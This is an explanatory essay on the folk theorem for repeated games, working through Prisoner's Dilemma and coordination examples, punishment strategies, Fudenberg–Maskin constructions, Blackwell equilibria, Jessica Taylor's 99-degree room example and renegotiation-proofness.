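# The folk theorem for repeated games, and how seeing less of the history or source code changes what cooperation can be guaranteed

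## What is a repeated game, and what would count as a guarantee of cooperation?

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, called the stage game, over and over, and each can base their next choice on the earlier rounds. Two shops that set their prices every morning play a repeated game, and so do two countries that decide each year whether to keep to a fishing quota. Repetition lets players reward or punish each other for what they did in earlier rounds. This can make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested players who would not cooperate in a single meeting. According to the folk theorem, the best-known result in the field, patient players who observe everything can sustain almost any outcome in this way, including some that are bad for all of them.

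### Two stage games

Two small games illustrate most of what can happen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists Player 1's payoff first, then Player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The payoff is 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 against a defector. So two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

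Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, begin with a game that has no such temptation in it. With the labels A and B for the two actions, its payoffs are these:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players get the same payoff in every cell, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and both do best when both choose A. But a player who expects the other to choose B does better with B, which pays 1, than with A, which pays 0. If both players expect B, both choose it, so their expectations are correct and they keep getting 1.

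An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In the coordination game, only the payoff pair 2, 2 is efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every outcome except mutual defection is efficient. Even 3, −1 is efficient, because moving to 2, 2 would lower Player 1's payoff by 1. Aumann and Sorin call any efficient outcome "cooperative", so their definition includes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player exploits the other forever, which is not what most people mean by the word. This problem doesn't arise in the coordination game because it is a common-interest game, meaning that one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The players have nothing to bargain over, so if they fail to cooperate, a conflict of interest cannot be the reason.

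### Histories, strategies and the value of the future

A history is the record of every action taken so far. One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible histories, two rounds have sixteen, and t rounds have 4^t. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next action for every history the player might observe, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed the rule.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter from an economics course, gives three standard examples of strategies. A player who follows Grim cooperates until anyone defects, then defects forever. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. The third strategy is to always cooperate. If both players follow the same one of these strategies, they cooperate in every round. The three pairs differ only in what would happen after a defection,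 and that determines whether the cooperation is stable.

To compare strategies, players need a way to add up payoffs over time. The usual device is a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a payoff one round later is multiplied. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, gives two readings of it. It can stand for patience, or for the chance that the game goes on for another round (with δ = 0.9, a game that ends at random lasts ten rounds on average). If a player's payoffs in successive rounds are u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, the average discounted payoff is

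(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Multiplying the total by 1 − δ puts it on the scale of a single round, so a player who gets 2 in every round has an average of 2. A player who gets 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round has an average of 3(1 − δ), which is 0.3 when δ is 0.9.

Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on nobody knowing which round will be the last. If the players know the final round in advance, no one can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect what happens in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

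### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the players meet once, the Prisoner's Dilemma has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both defect. The coordination game then has three, one where both players choose A, one where both choose B, and one where both randomise.

When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated without a known end, two players who always cooperate are not in equilibrium, since either could defect in every round and collect 3 each time instead of 2. If both follow Grim, they are in equilibrium as long as they are patient enough. Following Grim gives each player an average of 2. Defecting gives 3 once and then 0 forever, an average of 3(1 − δ), which is no more than 2 when δ is at least 1/3.

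Nash equilibrium does not require threats to be credible, so a strategy can deter defection with a punishment that the punisher would not want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, whether or not that history occurs. To verify this, it is enough to check that no player, after any history, gains by departing from the strategy once and then returning to it. Ali proves this result, which is called the one-shot deviation principle.

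Grim passes the test when δ is at least 1/3. After a defection both players intend to defect for ever, and a player who cooperated alone would get −1 instead of 0, so carrying out the threat is each player's best reply. Tit-for-tat fails when δ is 0.9, for example. Suppose Player 2 alone defected in the last round. Under tit-for-tat Player 1 must now defect while Player 2 cooperates, and they swap roles every round after that. Player 1's payoffs run 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, with an average of (3 − δ)/(1 + δ), or about 1.1. Player 1 would do better to let the defection pass and cooperate once, which would bring both players back to steady cooperation and an average of 2. The same arithmetic shows that tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium when δ is 1/3 or more but subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/3. MIT OpenCourseWare gives 1/5 as the only subgame-perfect value for slightly different payoffs.

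### What a player can see

All of this assumed that both players observe the whole history. Sorin's definition of a repeated game in *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1992) has each player take into account what happened at earlier stages, "or more precisely what he knows about it". If a player receives only some signal about each round, such as part of what the other did, then a strategy assigns an action to each sequence of signals, so two histories that produce the same signals must get the same response.

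Changing what players observe changes which strategies are available to them. In a two-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who sees everything has five decisions to settle in advance, one for the first round and one for each of the four histories that could follow, so there are 32 possible strategies. A player who can respond only to the other's last action has three decisions and 8 strategies, and a player who sees nothing has two decisions and 4 strategies. In a longer game, the same restriction rules out particular threats. A player who sees only the other's last action can follow tit-for-tat but not Grim, because a partner who defected two rounds ago and has since cooperated looks the same as one who never defected.

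Limiting players to fewer strategies can make cooperation harder or easier to sustain. Players lose some of the threats that support cooperation, but they also lose some ways to deviate, so an equilibrium may survive because nobody can carry out the deviation that would have upset it. The overall effect has to be worked out case by case.

In an exercise set by Ali, people arrive one at a time, forever, and each decides whether to help the person just before them. The helper loses c and the person helped gains v, where v is larger than c. If everyone sees the full record, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone helps, because each person helps only if all their predecessors did. Anyone who refuses keeps c but loses the v that the next person would have given them. There is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody ever helps.

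Suppose instead that each person sees only what the previous person did. Your payoff depends on your own choice and on how the next person responds to it, and the next person cannot see what your predecessor did. You therefore face the same calculation whether or not your predecessor helped. Because c is neither zero nor equal to v, you are never indifferent, so without randomising you make the same choice in both cases. Your predecessor's choice therefore had no influence on yours, and your predecessor had no reason to help. The same is true of everyone in the line, so nobody helps in any subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomising. This result still holds if people see the last two actions, or the last hundred. Each person ignores the oldest action in view, because the next person cannot see it. This shortens everyone's effective memory by one action, and repeating the argument reduces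 it to zero.

In this example, seeing less narrowed the range of equilibria by removing the good one. The example is not a repeated game, since each person acts only once and never meets the same partner again, so it does not show what happens when the same two players keep meeting. It does show that fewer equilibria does not always mean better ones.

### Four claims about cooperation

People who say that repetition "leads to cooperation" may have any of four claims in mind:

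1. Some equilibrium is cooperative.
2. Every equilibrium is cooperative.
3. A player can secure a certain payoff whatever the others do.
4. Players who learn from experience, or populations that evolve, end up cooperating.

A guarantee is a lower bound on payoffs that holds in every outcome a theory allows. The last three claims are guarantees in this sense, but they cover different outcomes: all the equilibria, everything the other players might do, or everywhere the learning process might lead. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium is not a guarantee, because the players may be in a different equilibrium.

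The Grim calculation shows that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a cooperative equilibrium, and the coordination game has one in which both players choose A in every round. But both games also have uncooperative equilibria. If both players defect in every round regardless of history, they are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium at any discount factor, because a player who cooperates alone loses one unit in that round without changing later play. Choosing B in every round is also such an equilibrium, and it gives each player 1 per round when they could each get 2. Aumann and Sorin say in nearly these terms that the folk theorem makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, but that equilibrium does not assure it.

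A player acting alone can guarantee only a modest payoff. By always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets at least 0 in every round, however the other player reasons and even if they don't reason at all. No strategy guarantees more, because the other player might always defect too. In the coordination game, a player who picks A with probability 1/3 in each round has an expected payoff of 2/3 per round, whatever the other player does. This is again the most a player can guarantee, and it is less than the 1 that each player gets when they are stuck at B. These guarantees are robust, but they fall well short of cooperation.

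Whether players learn to cooperate is partly a question for experiments. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had people play many repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that cooperation declines with experience to low levels where no equilibrium supports it. An earlier version of the paper reports that cooperation need not rise with experience even where it is both an equilibrium action and risk dominant. Risk dominant means, roughly, that cooperation is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow Grim or to defect always. With the payoffs above, cooperation is an equilibrium action when δ is at least 1/3 and risk dominant when δ is at least 1/2. After pooling data from many such experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, conclude that cooperation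 is more likely to arise where an equilibrium supports it, which is weaker than a guarantee.

Full observation makes cooperation possible because players can see every defection and respond to it. Why might it still not guarantee cooperation? Would the guarantee be stronger if players saw or remembered less of the past, or if programs read less of each other's source code?

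## What does the folk theorem say, and why is it true?

The folk theorem describes which long-run average payoffs patient players can get in equilibrium when they repeatedly play the same stage game and see everything that happens. They can get any average that the stage game can produce, as long as it leaves each player above a certain floor. The range of possible averages and the floor depend only on the stage game, so we can work them out before considering strategies.

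### Feasible payoffs and the minmax floor

A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it on average. Players can mix outcomes by taking turns or by basing each round's actions on a coin toss that everyone sees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (2, 2), (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (0, 0). In the coordination game, they form a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) because the two players always get the same payoff.

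The floor is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. The others fix their actions, and the player then picks the best reply to them. For player i,

mᵢ = min (over the others' actions) of max (over i's own actions) of i's payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1's best reply yields 3 if Player 2 cooperates and 0 if Player 2 defects. Player 2 therefore does the most harm by defecting, so Player 1's minmax payoff is 0.

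In the coordination game, the minmax payoff depends on whether the opponent may randomise. Against a pure action, the player can get 2 by matching A or 1 by matching B, so the minmax payoff is 1. If the opponent instead picks A with probability p, the player gets 2p on average from A and 1 − p from B. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. The minmax payoff therefore falls to 2/3, because a random opponent is harder to match. A player who randomises can also guarantee 2/3 alone, and these two amounts are equal in any two-player game with randomising.

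A payoff is individually rational if it is at least the player's minmax payoff. No equilibrium can give a player less, because the player could always switch to the best reply in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this requirement removes the parts of the figure where someone gets less than 0. The remaining region has corners at (0, 0), (2, 2), (8/3, 0) and (0, 8/3). The players average (8/3, 0) if both cooperate in a third of the rounds and Player 1 defects alone in the rest. In the coordination game, the part of the line from 2/3 to 2 remains.

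### The Nash version and its proof

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the classical theorem as follows. For any feasible list of payoffs v that gives every player i strictly more than mᵢ, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player i gets an average of exactly vᵢ, provided the players discount the future little enough. Specifically, for each v there is a threshold below 1 such that the equilibrium exists for every δ between that threshold and 1. The players may need the public coin toss to get exactly v, but without it they can still get as close to v as they like by taking turns.

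The proof combines a plan with a threat. In *Aumann and Game Theory*, Sorin (2023) describes both as basic to all later work in the field.

1. The players agree on a path of play that pays v on average. With a public coin toss they can choose it so that, looking ahead from any round, everyone still expects v.
2. If player j alone departs from the path, the others switch to the actions that hold j to mⱼ, and they keep this up for ever. If several players depart in the same round, everyone ignores it, since a Nash equilibrium only has to deter players who deviate alone.
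3. Player j compares the gain with the loss. Let G be the most that anyone can gain in a single round by departing from the path. From the next round on, j gets at most mⱼ instead of vⱼ. A loss of vⱼ − mⱼ in every later round is worth δ(vⱼ − mⱼ)/(1 − δ) today, so j stays on the path if

G ≤ δ(vⱼ − mⱼ)/(1 − δ).

The left side is fixed, while the right side grows without limit as δ approaches 1 because vⱼ is larger than mⱼ. So the inequality holds for every player once δ is close enough to 1, which completes the proof.

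For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy in this proof is Grim, often called grim trigger. With G = 1 and vⱼ − mⱼ = 2, the inequality gives the threshold of 1/3 already found for Grim. In *Folk theorem with perfect monitoring*, Heller (2026) derives the threshold for any Prisoner's Dilemma as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. With Heller's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 1/2.

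The same threat can sustain much less equal arrangements. Suppose Player 2 cooperates in every round while Player 1 cooperates only in every second one. Player 1 then averages about 2.5 and Player 2 about 0.5. If δ is at least about 0.77, Player 2 still does better by cooperating, because defecting would mean getting 0 in every later round. Player 2 is most tempted to defect in rounds when both are meant to cooperate, since defecting gives 3 immediately, whereas cooperating gives 2 and is followed by a round that gives −1.

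Game theorists knew this argument in the 1950s, and the results became folklore because "no one explicitly claimed the authorship" (Rosenmüller, *Folk Theorems*). *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) cites Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions* for the early conjecture that rational players could cooperate if the game went on long enough. In 1959, Aumann gave the first formal definition of the infinitely repeated game and proved a stronger result, about equilibria in which no group of players can gain by deviating together. There is now a family of folk theorems. Stating one requires deciding what "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" mean, and how to add up payoffs that go on for ever (Rasmusen 1992).

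### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Punishing a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff, but in other games punishment can lower it a lot. Fudenberg and Maskin use a game with the following payoffs, with the two actions labeled "peace" and "attack" here.

| | Player 2 chooses peace | Player 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses peace** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
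| **Player 1 attacks** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

An attack hurts the attacker more than the victim, and peace is the better choice whatever the other player does. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, because a player under attack does best by staying peaceful. In the proof above, Player 2 punishes a deviation by attacking forever, which gives Player 2 −2 per round instead of the 1 it would get from peace. Player 2 would not want to do that, and if Player 1 realises this, the threat won't deter a deviation. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one.

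*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) avoided the problem with a milder threat. After any deviation, the players switch for ever to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. No player gains by abandoning this punishment, because each is already making a best reply to the others and no choice they make will affect later rounds. Patient players can therefore sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than some stage-game equilibrium.

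In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the coordination game, Friedman's threat is as harsh as any threat can be, so it supports every payoff above the minmax. Mutual defection is a stage-game equilibrium that gives both players their minmax payoff of 0. In the coordination game, the equilibrium in which both players pick A with probability 1/3 gives them 2/3, which is also the minmax payoff. In the peace-and-attack game, the threat supports nothing new, because the only stage-game equilibrium already gives both players 1, and they cannot both do better. In many economic examples, the threat supports some of the payoffs above the minmax but not all. Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce can punish a rival by flooding the market, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, and this can push profits below what the firms would earn in the one-shot equilibrium.

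A harsh threat is credible only if the players have a reason to carry it out. Aumann and Shapley's *Long Term Competition* (2013, circulated as a manuscript since 1976) and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (1979) give one for players who do not discount future payoffs. The players punish a deviator only long enough to wipe out the gain, then return to the original path. Anyone who fails to take part in the punishment is punished next, as is anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on without end. Rubinstein's players compare running totals of payoffs instead of discounted sums, and he concluded that requiring perfection changes the set of possible constant outcomes only "marginally".

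Discounting breaks this chain of punishments. Suppose the path in the peace-and-attack game gives each player an average payoff of only 0.01. A punisher loses 2 in every round, so the threatened punishment for refusing must be longer than the original one, and the next must be longer still. But a player who expects 0.01 per round can't lose more than 0.01/(1 − δ) in total by being held to 0, even for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin calculate the lowest δ at which each level works and find that these values rise towards 1, so whatever the players' discount factor, some level of the chain fails.

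Their solution for two players is to have them punish each other at the same time. After any deviation, each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original path. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts over.

In the peace-and-attack game, a single round of punishment can be enough to deter deviation. Let a public coin toss choose between mutual peace and mutual attack so that each player averages v, which is between 0 and 1. A player is tempted to deviate only when the toss calls for an attack, because staying peaceful then raises the payoff from −1 to 0. The punishment is one round of mutual attack, which gives −1 instead of the expected v. Deviating is therefore unprofitable if δ(1 + v) ≥ 1. The same condition deters a player from skipping the punishment round, since skipping also gains 1 and triggers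 another such round. So the strategies are subgame perfect whenever δ ≥ 1/(1 + v). A target of 0.5 requires a δ of at least 2/3, and a target of 0.01 requires about 0.99. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a construction like this works in every two-player game, for every feasible pair of payoffs strictly above the floor.

### Three or more players

With three players, there may be no combination of actions that holds all of them to their minmax payoffs at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore replace mutual punishment with a reward for the punishers. If player j deviates from the original path, the others hold j to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then everyone moves to a new path and stays on it. On the new path, j gets less than on the original one but still more than the minmax payoff. Each of the others gets a small amount ε more than if they had been the last to deviate.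 If any player k deviates during the punishment or afterwards, the process starts again with k as its target.

Punishing j may lower a punisher's payoff, but only for a fixed number of rounds, so the total loss is bounded. A punisher who refuses loses ε in every round of the final phase, which lasts forever, and this outweighs the loss from punishing when δ is close enough to 1. Player j also has a reason to accept the punishment, since deviating gains nothing in the current round and restarts the punishment.

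The construction works only if the players can reward the punishers without also rewarding j. Fudenberg and Maskin's dimension condition guarantees this by requiring the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid body rather than a flat surface or a line.

They also give an example in which the theorem fails without the condition. Three players each choose one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, everyone gets 1, and otherwise everyone gets 0. The minmax payoff is 0, because any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives any player less than 1/4, however patient the players are.

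In any round, each of the three players plans to choose the first action with some probability. At least two of these probabilities must be on the same side of one half. The remaining player can choose the action that those two favour, and all three then match with a probability of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So in every round, at least one player can secure 1/4 immediately. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. After a deviation the players must still be in some equilibrium, so the deviator gets at least w from then on. Therefore w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4.

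The three players always get the same payoff, so they cannot hurt one player without hurting themselves equally, and they have no way to reward anyone for doing it. Payoffs are also identical in the two-player coordination game, but the folk theorem needs no dimension condition there because two players can punish each other at the same time. For larger groups, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) with essentially working out which games satisfy the folk theorem under discounting.

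### What the players need to see and remember

Full observation matters in the second step of the proof, where a deviation triggers the punishment. The players must notice every deviation and agree on who deviated. If one player believes a punishment has started and another does not, the second is no longer responding to what the first actually does, and the comparison of gains and losses no longer holds.

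Players need to remember much less of the history than they need to observe. A thousand rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have 4^1000 possible histories, but a player using Grim only has to remember whether anyone has defected, which takes one bit. If the path is a cycle, as when Player 1 defects in every second round, the players must also remember their place in it.

Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies for three or more players need a few more bits, to record who deviated last and how many punishment rounds remain. With three players and ten-round punishments, the players must distinguish 34 situations: the original path, thirty stages of punishment and three reward phases. They can forget everything else, including what the deviator did and how often anyone had deviated before. Fudenberg and Maskin take the idea of such history-free punishments from Abreu, who showed that players who discount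 the future lose nothing by using them. Rubinstein's strategies need more memory, because the penalty for refusing to punish depends on how much of the earlier punishment was left, so the counter has no upper limit.

These few bits must still summarise the whole history correctly. Grim stores only one bit, but a player has to watch every round to keep it up to date.

### A known last round

The third step of the proof requires later rounds in which a deviator can lose something. No rounds follow a known last round, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation unravels back to the first round, as the previous section explained. This happens whether the game lasts ten rounds or a million, as long as everyone is rational and knows which round is last. Rubinstein calls the threats in such a game "false threats" and uses an infinite horizon to avoid them.

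The argument depends on the Prisoner's Dilemma having only one stage-game equilibrium. In the coordination game, the players could agree to finish with several rounds of A if everyone has kept to the plan, and several rounds of B otherwise. Both endings are equilibria, so the threat of finishing with B is credible even in the last round. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Benoit and Krishna (1985) with results like the folk theorem for long finite games that have several stage-game equilibria.

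A little doubt about the other player can also restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small probability of being "crazy", for example of following Grim to the end even against their own interest. With a probability of 1% and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, a rational player who defects with k rounds to go gets at most 3 in total, because both players defect from then on. A player who follows Grim instead gets 2k if the partner is crazy and at worst −1 if not, for an expected total of at least 0.01 × 2k − 0.99. This is more than 3 once k reaches 200. So there is an equilibrium in which rational players cooperate until fewer than 200 rounds remain, which is about 98% of a 10,000-round game.

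But the result depends heavily on the kind of irrationality. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a suitable kind, even with a probability as small as one likes, can produce approximately any payoffs that the infinite game allows. A small perturbation therefore doesn't favour cooperation in itself. To predict cooperation, one also has to argue that some kinds of irrational player are more plausible than others.

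### Which equilibrium, and how patient?

The folk theorem gives a set of possible payoffs but no way to choose among them. The set includes the payoffs from mutual cooperation, from the arrangement in which Player 1 defects every second round, and from outcomes that are bad for everyone.

The theorem also does not determine what happens at a particular discount factor. It guarantees only that for each target, some δ is high enough, and the δ required can be very close to 1 if the target is only just above the floor. The range of equilibria can also change abruptly as δ rises. In one Prisoner's Dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin describe, perpetual defection is the only equilibrium for every δ below 1/2, and many others appear when δ reaches 1/2.

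In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual theory can rule out almost no combination of actions, and that its equilibria may depend on everyone knowing the exact discount factor. Real players seldom know how long a relationship will last or what interest rates will be. The paper therefore uses a stricter concept, Blackwell equilibrium, which requires one set of strategies to remain an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. The name comes from a criterion Blackwell proposed in 1962 for decision problems.

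Grim passes this test because it works at every δ from 1/3 upwards, and all of Friedman's equilibria pass too. Punishments that require the punishers to randomise are more difficult. A player randomises willingly only if the actions in the mixture are equally good. If one action gives a higher payoff now, the punisher must get a higher payoff later for choosing the others, so later play has to depend on which action came up. Fudenberg and Maskin use these adjustments to show that random punishments work even when players see only the actions and not the coin tosses behind them. But the size of the adjustment has to match the discount factor exactly.

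Cavounidis and colleagues prove that nobody can get around this. Write d₀ for the difference between what two actions pay in the current round, d₁ for the difference they make to the expected payoff in the next round, and so on. A player who is indifferent at every δ in some range needs

d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + … = 0

throughout that range. A power series that equals zero on a whole interval has only zero coefficients, so d₀ must be zero. In a Blackwell equilibrium, then, players randomise only between actions that pay them the same in the current round.

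This can raise the floor. Cavounidis and colleagues give a game in which Player 2 can hold Player 1 to a payoff of 1/2 by mixing two actions equally. One of these actions always gives Player 2 a higher payoff than the other in the current round, so Player 2 is never indifferent between them in that round. The harshest punishment that meets the new requirement holds Player 1 to 3/4, and the harshest one without randomising holds Player 1 to a payoff of 1. With this higher floor, and with the dimension condition now applying to two-player games as well, the folk theorem holds again. Every feasible list of payoffs above the new floor can be achieved in an equilibrium that remains an equilibrium at all higher discount factors.

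In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the coordination game, the floor stays the same because Friedman's threats already support every outcome strictly above it. So as long as the players see each other's actions perfectly, uncertainty about patience removes none of those outcomes, good or bad. The requirement is much more restrictive when observation is noisy. Cavounidis and colleagues find that if each player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gets only a private, independent signal of what the other did, and no signal ever rules out any action, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

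## Why does the theorem also allow outcomes that are bad for everyone?

The proof of the folk theorem works for any path that gives each player a higher average payoff than the punishment would. It uses only two facts about the path, the gain from leaving it and the average payoff from staying on it, so it doesn't matter whether the players could have done better on another path. A threat that keeps patient players to a good plan can therefore also keep them to a bad one.

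### Poor outcomes in the two games

The table lists four equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each, any departure from the path leads to permanent defection.

| Path | Average payoffs | Discount factors that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0, 0 | all |
| Both always cooperate | 2, 2 | 1/3 and above |
| Player 2 always cooperates, Player 1 only in every second round | about 2.5, 0.5 | about 0.77 and above |
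| Both cooperate in one round out of twenty | about 0.1, 0.1 | about 0.95 and above |

In the last of these, the players cooperate in rounds 1, 21, 41 and so on. They are tempted to defect only in those rounds, when defecting gains 1 but forfeits every later cooperative round, a loss of 2δ²⁰ + 2δ⁴⁰ + … = 2δ²⁰/(1 − δ²⁰). The loss is at least 1 when δ²⁰ ≥ 1/3, which is Grim's threshold with twenty rounds counted as one. The same strategies punish a player who cooperates in round 2, even though doing so gives the other player a payoff of 3. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) gives a milder example of such waste, in which partners do business only in odd months.

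More patience can let the players sustain more outcomes, but it doesn't steer them towards cooperation. At δ = 0.5 they can sustain full cooperation but not the one-in-twenty schedule, and at δ = 0.96 they can sustain both. The range of possible behaviour is wide too, as well as the range of average payoffs. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that subgame perfection rules out almost nothing an observer might see over a finite stretch of an infinite game.

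The lopsided cycle is bad only for Player 2, and it is Pareto efficient. Most attempts to remove bad equilibria target inefficient ones, so they don't rule this one out.

In the coordination game, play can stay at 1, 1 forever without any threat, even though the players have no conflict of interest. If they are patient enough, threats can keep them at a lower average payoff by punishing them for coordinating. Suppose they use a public coin toss to choose A together in two rounds out of five and different actions in the other three, for an average of 0.8. In a round where they are supposed to differ, a player can gain up to 2 by matching the other. If someone does this, both pick A with probability 1/3 from then on, which gives each an average of 2/3. The loss is then 2/15 in every later round, so matching stops being worthwhile once δ reaches 15/16.

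### A room at 99 degrees

Jessica Taylor devised a more vivid example. A hundred people each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100 degrees Celsius. In each ten-second round, the room's temperature is the average of the dials, and everyone's payoff is the negative of that temperature. Turning down your own dial always cools the room, so in a single round everyone would choose 30.

In the repeated game, everyone sets their dial to an expected level, which starts at 99. If anyone sets a dial below the expected level, the level for the next round is 100, and otherwise it is 99. Suppose one person turns their dial down to 30. The average falls to (99 × 99 + 30)/100 = 98.31, which is 0.69 degrees cooler for one round. In the next round everyone sets 100, which is 1 degree hotter than it would otherwise have been. That person doesn't benefit from deviating if δ is at least 0.69.

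Nobody gains by sitting out the punishment either. A person who chooses 30 while the others set 100 lowers that round's temperature from 100 to 99.3, a gain of 0.7, but the next round is then at 100 instead of 99, a loss of δ after discounting. So when δ is at least 0.7, the strategies are subgame perfect, and everyone has a reason to carry out the threat.

*Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a blog post that retells the example, uses a different threat, in which everyone sets 100 for ever after a deviation. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Once everyone is setting 100 for ever, a person who turns down to 30 gains 0.7 in every round and faces no further punishment. A commenter on the post argues that punishing people who fail to punish could not fix this, because nobody can be forced above 99.3. Taylor's rule does fix it, because it always allows a return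 to 99. One round at 100 followed by 99 for ever averages 100(1 − δ) + 99δ, which is no more than 99.3 when δ is at least 0.7.

The 99.3 is the minmax temperature. If the other 99 people all set 100, the best reply is 30, and (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3. The blog post remarks that the construction works for any level between 30 and 100, and this is too generous, as the same commenter notes. If the agreed level were 99.5, anyone could do better by choosing 30 in every round. For an agreed level T, Taylor's rule works when

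δ ≥ 0.7/(100 − T),

and some δ below 1 satisfies this only if T is below 99.3. Patient people can therefore sustain every level from 30 up to, but not including, 99.3.

Identical payoffs protected the three players in Fudenberg and Maskin's matching game, where no combination of actions held all of them down at once. They give no such protection here, because setting every dial to 100 hurts everybody. Two people acting together would break the arrangement. If they keep their dials at 30 while the other 98 set 100 for ever, the room averages 98.6, and all hundred are better off than at 99. The arrangement is still a Nash equilibrium, because that concept considers only deviations by one player.

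### Renegotiation

If two people could escape a bad outcome by acting together, perhaps theorists should ask whether the group would agree to carry out its threats. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise this question about Grim. After a defection, either player could propose going back to 2 each instead of staying at 0, and the other would gain by accepting. A player who foresees this will not fear the punishment.

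Farrell and Maskin therefore call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both players than another. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. Grim fails it because the mutual cooperation it prescribes before any defection is better for both players than the mutual defection it prescribes afterward.

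Cooperation can still be sustained with a different punishment. A player who defects does penance by cooperating for one round while the other defects, and then both cooperate again. The original defection gains the player 1 but loses 3 in the next round, when the player gets −1 instead of 2. Refusing the penance also gains 1 and loses 3 a round later, because the penance starts again. Neither deviation is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/3. The punisher gets 3 during the penance, so the players would never both prefer to skip it. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) with showing that cooperation passes the weak test at exactly the discount factors at which it is sustainable at all.

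Bad outcomes also pass the test. Permanent defection passes because all its continuations are the same, so none is better for both players than another. The strict one-in-twenty schedule fails, since both players are better off just before a cooperative round than just after it. But they can spread the same amount of cooperation evenly, each cooperating with probability 1/20 in every round, and punish deviations by penance. If they can observe each other's randomising, as Farrell and Maskin assume, this gives each player 0.1 and passes the test when δ is at least 10/11. Farrell and Maskin find that in this Prisoner's Dilemma every feasible payoff above the minmax passes if the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a wrong step in the proof of the general theorem behind that result and repaired it under slightly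 more demanding conditions. The 0.1 example doesn't depend on the theorem, because one can check the penance directly.

The weak test rules out more when all players have identical payoffs. If two continuations differ in value, everyone prefers the same one, so the test requires all continuations to have the same value. Deviating then can't lower a player's later payoffs, so only equilibria of the stage game remain. In Taylor's room, only 30 degrees remains. In the coordination game, payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3 remain, so the players can still be stuck at B.

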